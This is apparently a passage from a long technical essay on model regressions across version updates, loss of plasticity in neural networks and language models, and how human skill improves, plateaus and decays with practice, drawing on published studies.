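Regressions occur because training depends partly on chance. If two models each get 10% of cases wrong and their errors are unrelated, replacing one with the other breaks 90 of 1,000 cases and fixes 90 others, with no change in accuracy. Real models share many errors, so both numbers are usually lower. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found regressions in language tasks after even the slightest changes to training.

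Yan and colleagues introduced the standard measure for image classifiers in 2021. It is the number of regressions divided by the total number of cases, which is 4% in the example above. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues used the same measure for language models, fine-tuning the old and new versions on the same tasks. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1, accuracy on a test of everyday situations rose only from 72.7% to 72.9%, while 10.3% of answers changed from right to wrong. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 20%. Regressions were less common when the new model was much better. For example, when Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, accuracy rose by 8 points and 3.1% of answers regressed.

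In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured regressions as a share of only the cases that the old model got right, which gives higher rates. The table shows some of their results for open models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
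| Llama 3 to 3.1 | School mathematics | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Competition mathematics | +23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Multiple choice, many subjects | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The highest rates may overstate how much knowledge the new models lost. The old Mistral model solved few of the competition problems, and some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses. In the multiple-choice test, the models had to answer without working through the question. Still, every update in the table raised average accuracy and made some right answers wrong.

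One remedy is to train the new model partly to imitate the old one. Echterhoff and colleagues add a small set of weights to the new model. When this modified model predicts a token in the training data wrongly, training moves its probabilities towards those of the old model. Otherwise, training moves them towards those of the ordinary new model. For Llama on the test of everyday situations, this cut regressions from 10.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and regressions rose slightly for Phi 2 on the same test. *FlipGuard* (2024) describes a related method, focal distillation, which gives certain examples extra weight during training.

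Combining the outputs of several new models can also reduce regressions, because some of their chance differences cancel out. Averaging the old and new models' weights takes less compute. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), it reduced regressions by up to a factor of three in text classifiers retrained on new data, while keeping the accuracy gain. But Harmon and colleagues found that averaging did not reliably prevent forgetting in larger language models, possibly because training had moved the weights further apart.

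A company can also keep the old model and send it the requests that the new one seems most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this on three updates, using the difference between the two models' probabilities to choose 10% of requests for the old model. This repaired 27% to 31% of the regressions, but overall accuracy changed by only −0.3, 0 and +1.8 points, because the old model got some of the other requests wrong that the new one had got right.

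## Whether a network can go on learning

The fifth premise is that the thousandth round of retraining can change a model as effectively as the first. A network that gradually becomes worse at learning new material is losing plasticity. This is a different failure from forgetting, which researchers detect by retesting a model on old material. To detect loss of plasticity, they train the model on new material and compare its progress with that of a fresh network or an earlier copy.

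Losing plasticity harms a model that has to keep up with drift, though not one that has nothing more to learn. In the earlier example of changing spam, each week's retraining removed half of the excess error, which settled at 4 percentage points. If retraining removed only a tenth, the excess would settle at 20 points.

### Two thousand image tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to test whether a network can go on learning. They paired 1,000 kinds of object at random to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. They trained a network on each task in turn, with 250 passes through 1,200 images, and tested it on 200 others. The network kept its weights between tasks, except those in the final layer, which the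 researchers reset each time. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling accuracy would mean the network had become worse at learning.

Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). By then, the deep network's extra layers gave it almost no advantage over a linear network, which, like the spam filter, has a single layer of weights. The linear network could not decline in this test, because its only layer was the one the researchers reset. Changing the step size altered when the deep network's decline began but did not prevent it.

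*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks keep their plasticity in general. But linear networks cannot learn patterns such as exclusive-or, so switching to them would keep the fifth premise true but make the first false.

Dohare and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk. With a standard algorithm, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, and then its performance collapsed, even though the task never changed. By 20 million steps it failed every time. Experiments of this kind usually stop at 3 million steps, too early to show the collapse. Both failures contributed, as the robot forgot how to walk well and then could not relearn it.

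### Old weights and fresh weights on the same data

A developer who receives new data often still has the old data and can train on all of it, either from the existing weights (a warm start) or from scratch. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) compared the two methods as data arrived in batches. Warm starts helped when labelled data was scarce, but when it was plentiful, the warm-started network did worse on unseen examples than one trained from scratch on the same data.

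Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes the weights before each new round of training:

starting weights = λ × old weights + γ × fresh random weights

This is an ordinary warm start when λ = 1 and γ = 0, and a fresh start when λ = 0 and γ = 1. Values in between keep part of what the network has learned. According to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), the method did better than retraining from scratch in Ash and Adams' setting.

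Dohare and colleagues found that the harm from old weights can take many rounds to appear. They trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, each time using all the data so far. Until it reached 40 kinds, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same data. After that it fell behind, and at 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower.

Ash and Adams' networks could still fit their training data but generalised less well, whereas the networks in the other experiments mostly lost the ability to fit new tasks. Dohare and colleagues do not know whether the two problems have the same cause.

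### Why learning slows

A trained network differs from a new one only in its weights, so the trained weights must be a worse starting point than random ones. Dohare and colleagues looked for the reason by training a network on a sequence of 800 tasks. In each task, the network learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled into a new arrangement. Three things changed in the network as it lost plasticity.

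*Units became inactive.* A unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs, much as the spam filter does. In a common design called ReLU, it passes on the total if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the total is negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero and training stops changing them. Up to a quarter of the units had become inactive in this way after 800 tasks.

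The weights grew, which can slow learning in two ways. Large weights can make the loss steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so training needs small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep directions and makes little progress in the flat ones. In networks that use normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, the direction of a list of weights often matters more than its length, and a step of the same size turns a longer list less. A sideways step of 0.1 turns a list of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but a list of length 10 by only 0.57 degrees.

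*Representations used fewer dimensions.* Many units came to carry nearly the same information. The researchers measured this with the effective rank. They calculated what share p of a layer's activity lay along each independent direction (using singular values), and then

effective rank = e^(−sum of p × ln p)

The effective rank is 4 if four directions have equal shares, but about 1.2 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. A network in the second case has few distinct features to use for a new task.

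These changes do not fully explain the problem. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, made the loss of plasticity worse without worsening any of the three measures.

### Continual backpropagation

Random starting weights give a new network a wide variety of units, but standard training supplies this variety only once. Dohare and colleagues' algorithm, continual backpropagation, keeps renewing it. (Backpropagation is the usual way of calculating gradients in a network with several layers.) After each ordinary training step, the program does the following in every hidden layer:

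1. It updates a score for each unit's usefulness. A unit's current contribution is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. An output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 give 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The new score is 0.99 × the old score + 0.01 × this contribution.
2. It excludes recently reset units, which have not had time to become useful. In the ImageNet test, this protection lasted for 100 updates.
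3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. With 512 units and a fraction of 1 in 100,000, the counter passes 1 after about 200 steps.
4. When the counter passes 1, the program resets the unit with the lowest score and subtracts 1 from the counter. The unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.

Because its outgoing weights are zero, the reset unit does not affect the network's output until training finds a use for it.

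With this algorithm, the ImageNet network still learned well after 5,000 tasks. Its final accuracy was slightly above that of a fresh network, and its old weights helped it learn faster. On the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for the fresh network. The algorithm also removed the deficit on the 100 kinds of object. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it let the walking robot keep improving throughout 50 million steps.

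A penalty on large weights by itself prevented the decline on ImageNet. On the robot, it worked only when it was so strong that the robot never learned to walk really well.

Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting. It scores each unit on current data, so it can reset a unit that was important for an older task.

### Language models that are harder to fine-tune

Most of these networks were tiny by current standards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues looked for a related problem in language models. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. But after the researchers fine-tuned both to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was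 up to 3% worse at following them and about 2% worse on standard tests. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such effect at up to 3 trillion tokens.

To find the cause, the researchers pretrained small models for different lengths of time and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so beyond some point the extra damage from fine-tuning can outweigh the benefit of more pretraining. Smaller fine-tuning steps reduce the damage, but the model may learn less of the new task.

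Researchers dispute whether this counts as loss of plasticity. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that heavily pretrained models learn new things and forget old ones more readily. They attribute this to sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values. If the sharpness is s, moving the weights a distance d in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ½sd². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.05 at a sharpness of 10 and 0.5 at a sharpness of 100.

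Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of pretraining, which lets training settle in sharper valleys. With step size η and a valley of sharpness s, one step changes the distance from the bottom from d to (1 − ηs)d. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last and training cannot stay in the valley. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises this limit from 20 to 200. The formula describes simple gradient descent, and nobody has proved that language models follow it closely. But *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that avoiding sharp regions delayed the problem in models with 60 million weights.

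Springer and colleagues' results partly fit this account. When they taught OLMo-1B to interpret images, longer pretraining increased the damage to old skills but did not harm the new one. The decline in following instructions looks more like worse learning, although following instructions also depends on general abilities that fine-tuning may have damaged.

### Direct tests in 2026

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, separated learning from forgetting more cleanly. They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a language outside the cycle, measured how quickly the copy's loss fell, and then discarded the copy.

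At first, training on the other languages usually helped the models learn Vietnamese. Later it began to hinder them. The turning point came after the first cycle for the models with 5 million and 12 million weights, and after the seventh for one with 83 million. Even the largest, with 314 million, eventually passed it. The researchers fitted a formula to the turning points:

number of 5-billion-token rounds = 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.8269

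A model ten times as large therefore reaches the turning point after about 6.7 times as many tokens. The formula predicts a turning point after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights, and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Springer and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so some released models may already have passed this point.

That prediction extends the formula to models more than 20 times larger than any the researchers tested. A model past the turning point learns Vietnamese less efficiently than it did at its best, but the changes were small. The result suggests that learning efficiency declines slowly, and later in larger models, but it doesn't establish how much the decline matters in the largest ones.

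### How far the problem applies to modern models

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) gives several reasons to expect less trouble in practice. Normalisation and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, can substantially reduce loss of plasticity. Some researchers think that abrupt switches between tasks exaggerate this loss. Large pretrained models also show less interference. Developers already train these models in several very different stages, which would not work if the models quickly lost the ability to learn.

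Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' models lost plasticity despite having normalisation and a standard amount of weight decay. More weight decay might have helped. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights and then fine-tuned them on a range of tasks. The best amount of weight decay for later fine-tuning was three to ten times the usual amount. In a billion-weight model with long pretraining, this larger amount made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards. Developers who choose settings by pretraining loss alone can therefore lose some plasticity without noticing.

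The problem also occurs without abrupt switches. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw it in their three smallest models when they mixed all eight languages throughout training, although the model with 27 million weights took 475 billion tokens to fall below its initial performance, compared with 320 billion when the languages switched abruptly. Dohare and colleagues had earlier found it in a tiny network whose inputs changed gradually.

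The success of today's training stages is good evidence that a network can keep learning through a handful of rounds. It is weaker evidence for hundreds, because Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss accumulates and may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. Lampinen does not claim that the problem has disappeared, but thinks the main weakness of current models is that they gain less than people do from earlier learning when they start on a new subject.

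### The argument that learning must never stop

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, and his former student Khurram Javed go further. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue for what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is far more complex than any model, if only because it contains many other minds, so every model is a rough approximation. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the model is dealing with, so the model has to keep learning as it moves from one part to another.

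This can be true even if the right answers never change. Suppose a model can represent only straight lines, and the true relation is the curve y = x². The best line has a slope of 2 near x = 1 and a slope of 6 near x = 3, so the model must relearn when the inputs move. In Dohare and colleagues' gradual test, which had the same structure, a network with five hidden units had to imitate a fixed network with 100.

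If Sutton and Javed are right, the first premise fails for most real tasks, and retraining is permanent maintenance. Their argument is most convincing for tasks that depend on other people, whose behaviour no model can capture fully, and weaker for narrow tasks with stable rules. It also does not show that the weights must always change, since a fixed model can adapt to new information in its input, as the heating forecasters did. Sutton replies that a language model's concepts came from changing its weights, and that it should be able to go on forming new ones.

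Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Under the proposed cure, the training program would learn a separate step size for every weight, keeping most step sizes tiny so that a new example disturbs little of what the model knows. It would also keep introducing new units, as continual backpropagation does. Javed says that developers could not apply these methods to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from scratch, because the model must learn how to learn along with everything else.

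Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop this approach, and they say they will work on the combination over the next few years. The published results, which come from small networks, support the part about new units. In Scienceline's *AI can't learn forever* (2025), Clare Lyle, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said "the jury's still out" on whether continual backpropagation will work at larger scales.

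### Continuing or starting again

For a few rounds of retraining, starting from the existing weights usually works better than starting from scratch. In the test with 100 kinds of object, it was an advantage for the first eight rounds. Over many rounds, starting from scratch can become the better choice. A developer who always continues from the latest version may not notice, because the model can still do well on everything it has already learned.

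Retraining from random weights restores plasticity, but Dohare told Scienceline that each training cycle at ChatGPT's scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A fresh start also helps a language model less than a small network, because long pretraining may reduce plasticity. A new model pretrained on more data than the last could therefore be harder to fine-tune from the outset.

A developer can use less compute by keeping a copy of the pretrained model and, for each release, fine-tuning that copy on all the corrections collected so far. The tenth release is then one round of fine-tuning away from the pretrained model instead of ten. This should limit the loss that builds up over successive rounds, but each release needs more fine-tuning than the one before, and the developer has to keep all the old corrections.

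Developers can use Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' test to decide when to start again from scratch. Before each release, they would train a copy of the current model on unfamiliar material, compare its progress with an early version's progress on the same material, and discard the copy. If the current model learns more slowly, further corrections will take more training or achieve less, even if its error on familiar material is still falling.

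## How human skill develops with practice and when it stops improving

Unlike a developer retraining a model, people cannot start again from scratch, so whatever they practise has to build on what they have already learned or compete with it. As with retraining, practice may lead to lasting competence, or it may only hold a skill at some level for as long as the practice continues. Practice nearly always brings improvement at first, but many people stop improving well short of what they could do, and most skills fade without use.

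### The law of practice

People who repeat a task usually get much faster at first and then improve more and more slowly. Psychologists long described this with a power law:

T = a·n^(−b)

The formula T = an^(−b) gives the time T taken on attempt n, where a is the time taken on the first attempt and b sets how quickly the person improves. If b is 0.3, each doubling of practice cuts the time by about 19% (2^(−0.3) ≈ 0.81). Someone who needs 100 seconds for the first attempt needs 81 for the second, 50 for the tenth, 25 for the hundredth and 13 for the thousandth. With this value of b, halving the time always takes about ten times as much practice. The formula is the same as that for a model's learning curve with the floor set to zero, so it implies that improvement slows but never ends.

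On an exponential curve, each attempt instead removes the same share of the time that practice can still remove, so the person soon comes close to a floor. In 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that individuals follow exponential curves and that the power law comes from averaging them. Suppose two people each start 40 seconds above their best possible time. One halves this excess in every session, and the other reduces it by 10%. Their average excess falls by 30% in the first session, 12% in the sixth and 10% in the eleventh. Neither person's rate changes, but the average slows down as a power law would because the fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain.

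In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues accept this objection but point out that both curves assume improvement is fastest at the start, which is sometimes clearly false. In most of the tasks they examined, a delayed exponential curve fit best, with improvement starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off.

All these curves describe speed. A person can get faster at doing something wrong, so a smooth curve for time is no evidence that errors are disappearing.

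### Plateaus and new methods

Individual learning is often less regular than any of these formulas predicts. In the 1890s Bryan and Harter found that Morse code operators went through long periods without improvement, then got past them by reorganising how they worked. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) reports that Keller later showed better training could avoid these plateaus.

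Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, suggest that a plateau may end with a dip in performance while a person tries a new method, followed by a leap if the method works. For example, a two-finger typist who has settled at 40 words a minute might fall to 20 on starting to use all ten fingers, then reach 60 some months later. More two-finger practice might never have brought the typist to 60, but anyone who judged the new method after a week would have given it up.

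Averaging across learners hides the dips and leaps in each person's progress. Destefano and Gray studied nine people learning a video game, Space Fortress, and found that the average curve did not represent the progress of any of them. They argue that researchers should not dismiss the ups and downs as noise, although they accept that stress, motivation and the time of day cause some of them. A dip followed by a leap is reasonable evidence that the learner switched to a new method, but a dip alone could have one of these other causes.

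### Settling for good enough

Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, writes that people reach an acceptable level in most everyday activities, such as driving or typing, in less than 50 hours. The skill then becomes automatic and takes little effort, but the person loses some control over it and finds it hard to change. In his account, most professionals likewise reach a stable, average level and stay there for the rest of their careers.

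People often stop improving far below their limit. Ericsson and his co-authors cite a study from the early 1920s in which typesetters with about ten years' experience started receiving a bonus for higher output. Over 20 weeks, their performance rose by 58% to 97%. In an older study, experienced typesetters improved by up to 25% just because a researcher kept testing them.

In 1921, the psychologist Edward Thorndike suggested that people stop improving because they have too many other things to improve, don't know how to direct their practice, or don't care enough. This is a simpler explanation than automation. The typesetters fit it better, since a bonus would not have helped them so much if automatic habits had been very hard to change. Matuschak, in *People generally develop skills to a plateau and then stop*, adds that people may not notice that improvement is possible. Whatever the cause,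 a flat curve shows that a person has stopped improving under present conditions, but it is little evidence of what they could do under others.

### Deliberate practice and its critics

Ericsson and his co-authors proposed that continued improvement requires a particular kind of effort, which they called deliberate practice. Their model was the training of classical musicians. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, give four criteria:

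1. A qualified teacher works with the student individually and decides what the student can improve next.
2. The student can form a clear mental picture of the goal, such as how a passage should sound.
3. The teacher sets an exercise that gives immediate feedback on each attempt.
4. The student repeats the exercise, changing something each time, until the attempts approach the goal.

Playing a piece through for pleasure or performing it in public does not count as deliberate practice. In the 1993 study, the most accomplished musicians reported an average of around 10,000 hours of solitary practice by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished groups. Malcolm Gladwell turned this figure into a rule for success in any field, but Ericsson and Harwell reject the idea of a fixed threshold and estimate that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

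The 1993 paper also claimed that differences in practice could largely explain differences in performance between people. In *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions* (2014), Macnamara and colleagues tested this claim by combining 88 studies. The table shows how much of the variance in performance the amount of practice predicted, including corrected figures from *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020).

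| Field | As published in 2014 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |

The amount of practice behind a given skill level also varies widely from person to person. In a study of a chess club in Buenos Aires, players who became masters reported between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice before reaching that level.

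Ericsson and Harwell reply that the 88 studies counted many activities that were not deliberate practice, including competitions. When they kept only the studies that met their own criteria, which also allowed well-directed practice without a teacher, the share of variance explained by practice rose to 29%. Correcting for random measurement error raised it to 61%. This correction divides the share by the reliability of both measures, where reliability is the proportion of a measure's variance that is not random error. With a reliability of 0.8 for each, 29% would become 29 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8) = 45%, so 61% implies considerably noisier measurements. Most of the disagreement about whether practice explains "most" of the variance is therefore about which studies to include and how badly people remember their hours of practice.

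Hambrick and colleagues object that Ericsson's definition of deliberate practice has changed. He sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes let performers design their own. In an earlier reply he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as support. This is a serious problem for the theory, because nobody can test a claim about deliberate practice without knowing what counts as deliberate practice.

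The debate over how much practice explains differences in skill between people has less bearing on whether practice improves a given person. Suppose two pianists each gain 10 points of skill for every 1,000 hours of practice. One starts at 60 and practises for 1,000 hours, and the other starts at 40 and practises for 3,000. Both end at 70, so the difference in their practice hours doesn't show up in their final skill, even though practice produced all of their improvement. Both sides of the debate accept that training can bring enormous gains. In one early experiment, a student who could at first repeat a typical seven random digits learned to repeat 79 after more than 200 hours of training.

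Gains from practice tend to be narrow. Ericsson and his co-authors note that experts remember typical material from their own field far better than other people do, but lose this advantage when the same material is arranged at random.

### Years of practice in medicine

Medicine is a harder test of whether skill keeps improving with practice, because doctors work for decades on problems that matter. *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) reviewed 62 evaluations that related doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or the quality of their care.

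| Result for doctors with more years in practice | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every measure | 32 |
| Worse on some measures, no difference on others | 13 |
| Better at first, then worse | 2 |
| No difference | 13 |
| Better on some or all measures | 2 |

All 12 studies of doctors' knowledge found that those who were older or had trained longer ago knew less. The evidence about patients' health was weaker, and three of the seven studies of it found no effect. The strongest of the seven covered 39,007 people in hospital with heart attacks and found that mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, but this estimate was only about twice its standard error.

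In one of the surveys, doctors under 40 were more likely than older ones to believe in heart-attack treatments that trials had shown to work, and less likely to believe in treatments that trials had discredited. The older doctors had probably learned the discredited treatments when they were still accepted, so forgetting would not explain why they still believed in them. Choudhry and colleagues think the most plausible general explanation is that doctors acquire their methods in training and may not update them regularly. A machine learning model makes the same kind of error when the correct answers drift after training and it is not retrained enough.

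The review mostly compares doctors of different ages at one time, so it does not show that individual doctors get worse. The younger doctors may simply have had better training, and may still be better than today's older doctors when they reach the same age. Following guidelines is only part of good care, and older doctors might have better judgement in complicated cases, which nobody had rigorously measured. Researchers may also have left out results that showed no effect of age. Many experienced doctors were exempt from the periodic examinations their younger colleagues had to take, so the review provides little evidence about what regular, compulsory updating would achieve. But it is strong evidence against the idea that years of work are enough to keep a doctor up to date.

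### When experience can be trusted

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains why experience produces real skill in some occupations and only confidence in others. Kahneman had long studied errors of judgement and Klein had long studied experts who judged well, but they agreed that skill depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

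Nurses in one newborn intensive-care unit met both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, using signs they could not at first describe, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible however much people practice.

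Feedback can also be clear but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true. The intensive-care model had the same problem, because its false alarms led to deaths that seemed to confirm its predictions.

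The two conditions can hold for one part of a job but not another. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at detecting signs of fraud. A doctor soon finds out whether a stitch has held, but seldom whether a drug has saved anyone. Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 10% to 8% of patients, and a doctor treats 20 such patients a year. The drug will prevent one death every two and a half years on average, too few for the doctor to notice. Only a large trial can supply that feedback, and the doctor has to learn the result by reading about it.

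People are poor judges of whether they have met these conditions. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of each new one. Even good feedback does not correct people's errors if they do not apply it to the case they are judging.

### Errors that survive exposure and correction

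Adults who learn a second language can keep making the same mistakes after decades of daily use. The linguist Larry Selinker called this fossilisation in 1972. Donna Lardiere, for example, recorded a Chinese speaker who had lived in the United States for about ten years. The woman marked the past tense in only about a third of the places where English requires it. Nearly nine years later the figure was much the same, although she almost always chose correctly between pronouns such as "he" and "him".

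The woman heard past-tense verbs every day, so lack of exposure can't explain the error. One likely reason is that listeners understand her anyway. Someone who hears "Yesterday I walk to work" replies to the meaning, so in ordinary conversation the speaker rarely finds out that anything was wrong. Habits from the first language may also matter, since Chinese verbs do not change with tense and Chinese words do not end in clusters of consonants like the one in "walked". Linguists disagree about how far age itself limits what adults can learn. A single case can't settle that or prove that an error is permanent.

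Explicit correction may not be enough either. A learner can know the rule, apply it in a written exercise and still drop the ending in conversation. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar gap among experts in statistics. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how large a sample they would use in various studies. The researchers relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the answer. Kahneman and Tversky recommended doing the calculation instead, which avoids the error but doesn't correct the faulty intuition.

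### When practice stops

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on how well skills last without practice. Performance was almost unchanged immediately after training, but had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person's score would then be lower than about 92% of the group's scores at the end of training. Physical skills lasted better than mental ones, and skills measured by speed lasted better than those measured by accuracy.

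A larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, used 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who stopped using a skill lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Errors can therefore return well before a person becomes noticeably slow.

The exact rates of skill loss are uncertain. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers workplace training, found moderate losses but no clear linear relation between the amount lost and the time without practice. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) attributes the lack of a definite answer to weaknesses in study design and measurement. It is clear enough, though, that most human skill needs maintenance even when the task stays the same, unlike the skill of a model with fixed weights.

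People usually relearn what they have forgotten more easily than they learned it the first time. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this by relearning lists of syllables he had partly forgotten. If a list takes 20 readings to learn and 12 to relearn a month later, the saving is 40%, even if the learner could recall none of it before starting again. A test after a long break can therefore overstate how much of a skill has been lost, and a short refresher may restore much of it.

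### Do decay and interference explain plateaus?

Forgetting could also explain why people stop improving while they are still practising. The essay *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* gives the example of a doctor who sees five diseases every week, five more every month and another five every year. If she forgets any disease she has not seen for more than a month or so, she will remember only about ten of them, however long she works.

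Gradual forgetting can produce the same balance. Suppose that each week a doctor learns 10 facts and forgets 2% of what she knows. Her knowledge levels off at 10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 facts, where she forgets as many each week as she learns. She gets within 5% of that level in about three years, and the next thirty years add almost nothing. Her learning is then maintenance, like the spam filter's, but it makes up for her own forgetting rather than for changes in the world.

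The essay also raises the objection that each review of a fact usually makes the memory last longer, so a working doctor should gradually build up permanent knowledge and keep improving. Interference might prevent this, because similar memories blend together. A doctor may start to confuse the symptoms of one disease with those of another, yet have no trouble learning something unrelated, such as karate. Experiments have established that memories interfere with each other, but the essay's evidence that this limits long-term skill is thin. Its main example is an acquaintance who could learn about twenty words a day in each of two languages, but no more than twenty in either.

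Neither decay nor interference explains the typesetters' plateau, which came from effort or method. They used their skill every working day, so it had little chance to decay, and a bonus would not have stopped their memories from interfering. Decay better explains plateaus in knowledge that people seldom use, such as the signs of a rare disease, and interference better explains plateaus on cases that are easy to confuse. Regular practice on rare cases should raise a plateau caused by decay, while a plateau caused by interference requires practice in telling similar cases apart. A second-language learner whom everyone already understands may instead need a listener who points out each missing word ending.

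## What comparisons between people and models can show

Most people get noticeably better at a new job in their first few months, though improvement with practice often stalls. A released language model keeps the same weights throughout its use. Some critics conclude that it can't become competent the way an employee does, and that retraining won't fix this. Several benchmarks from 2026 are relevant because they measure whether models improve when they repeat an unfamiliar task.

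### The argument from learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on technology, made the best-known version of the argument after spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with its production. He rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had become extremely good at their work, but the models stayed where they were. The argument has three steps:

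1. People become good at a job by examining their own failures and making many small improvements.
2. A released model can't do this, because its users can only rewrite its instructions.
3. Further training doesn't supply what is missing, because developers would have to build special exercises and scores for each small part of the job.

Patel compares rewriting a model's instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next student, who has never played. Nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the advice became. Patel's conclusion is about current methods, and he gave even odds that models would learn office work as easily as people do by 2032.

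The first step fits Patel's editors, who could find out quickly what their employer liked. It fits less well where feedback is slow or misleading, as the studies of experienced doctors showed. A fair comparison therefore measures models against what people learn from the same feedback, which may be much less than people could learn in principle.

The second step is nearly always true of a model's weights but not of its context, the text it is currently working with. Patel himself found that after he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next ones, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. Notes can carry over only the part of it that somebody wrote down. Patel describes a coding agent that undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

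*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the case for and against relying on notes. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, and a model with a large context and a good filing system might likewise not need to learn as people do. But a context is limited in size, finding the right note among millions of words is hard, and learning from text probably recombines concepts the model already has without forming new ones. Researchers can test how much notes can do.

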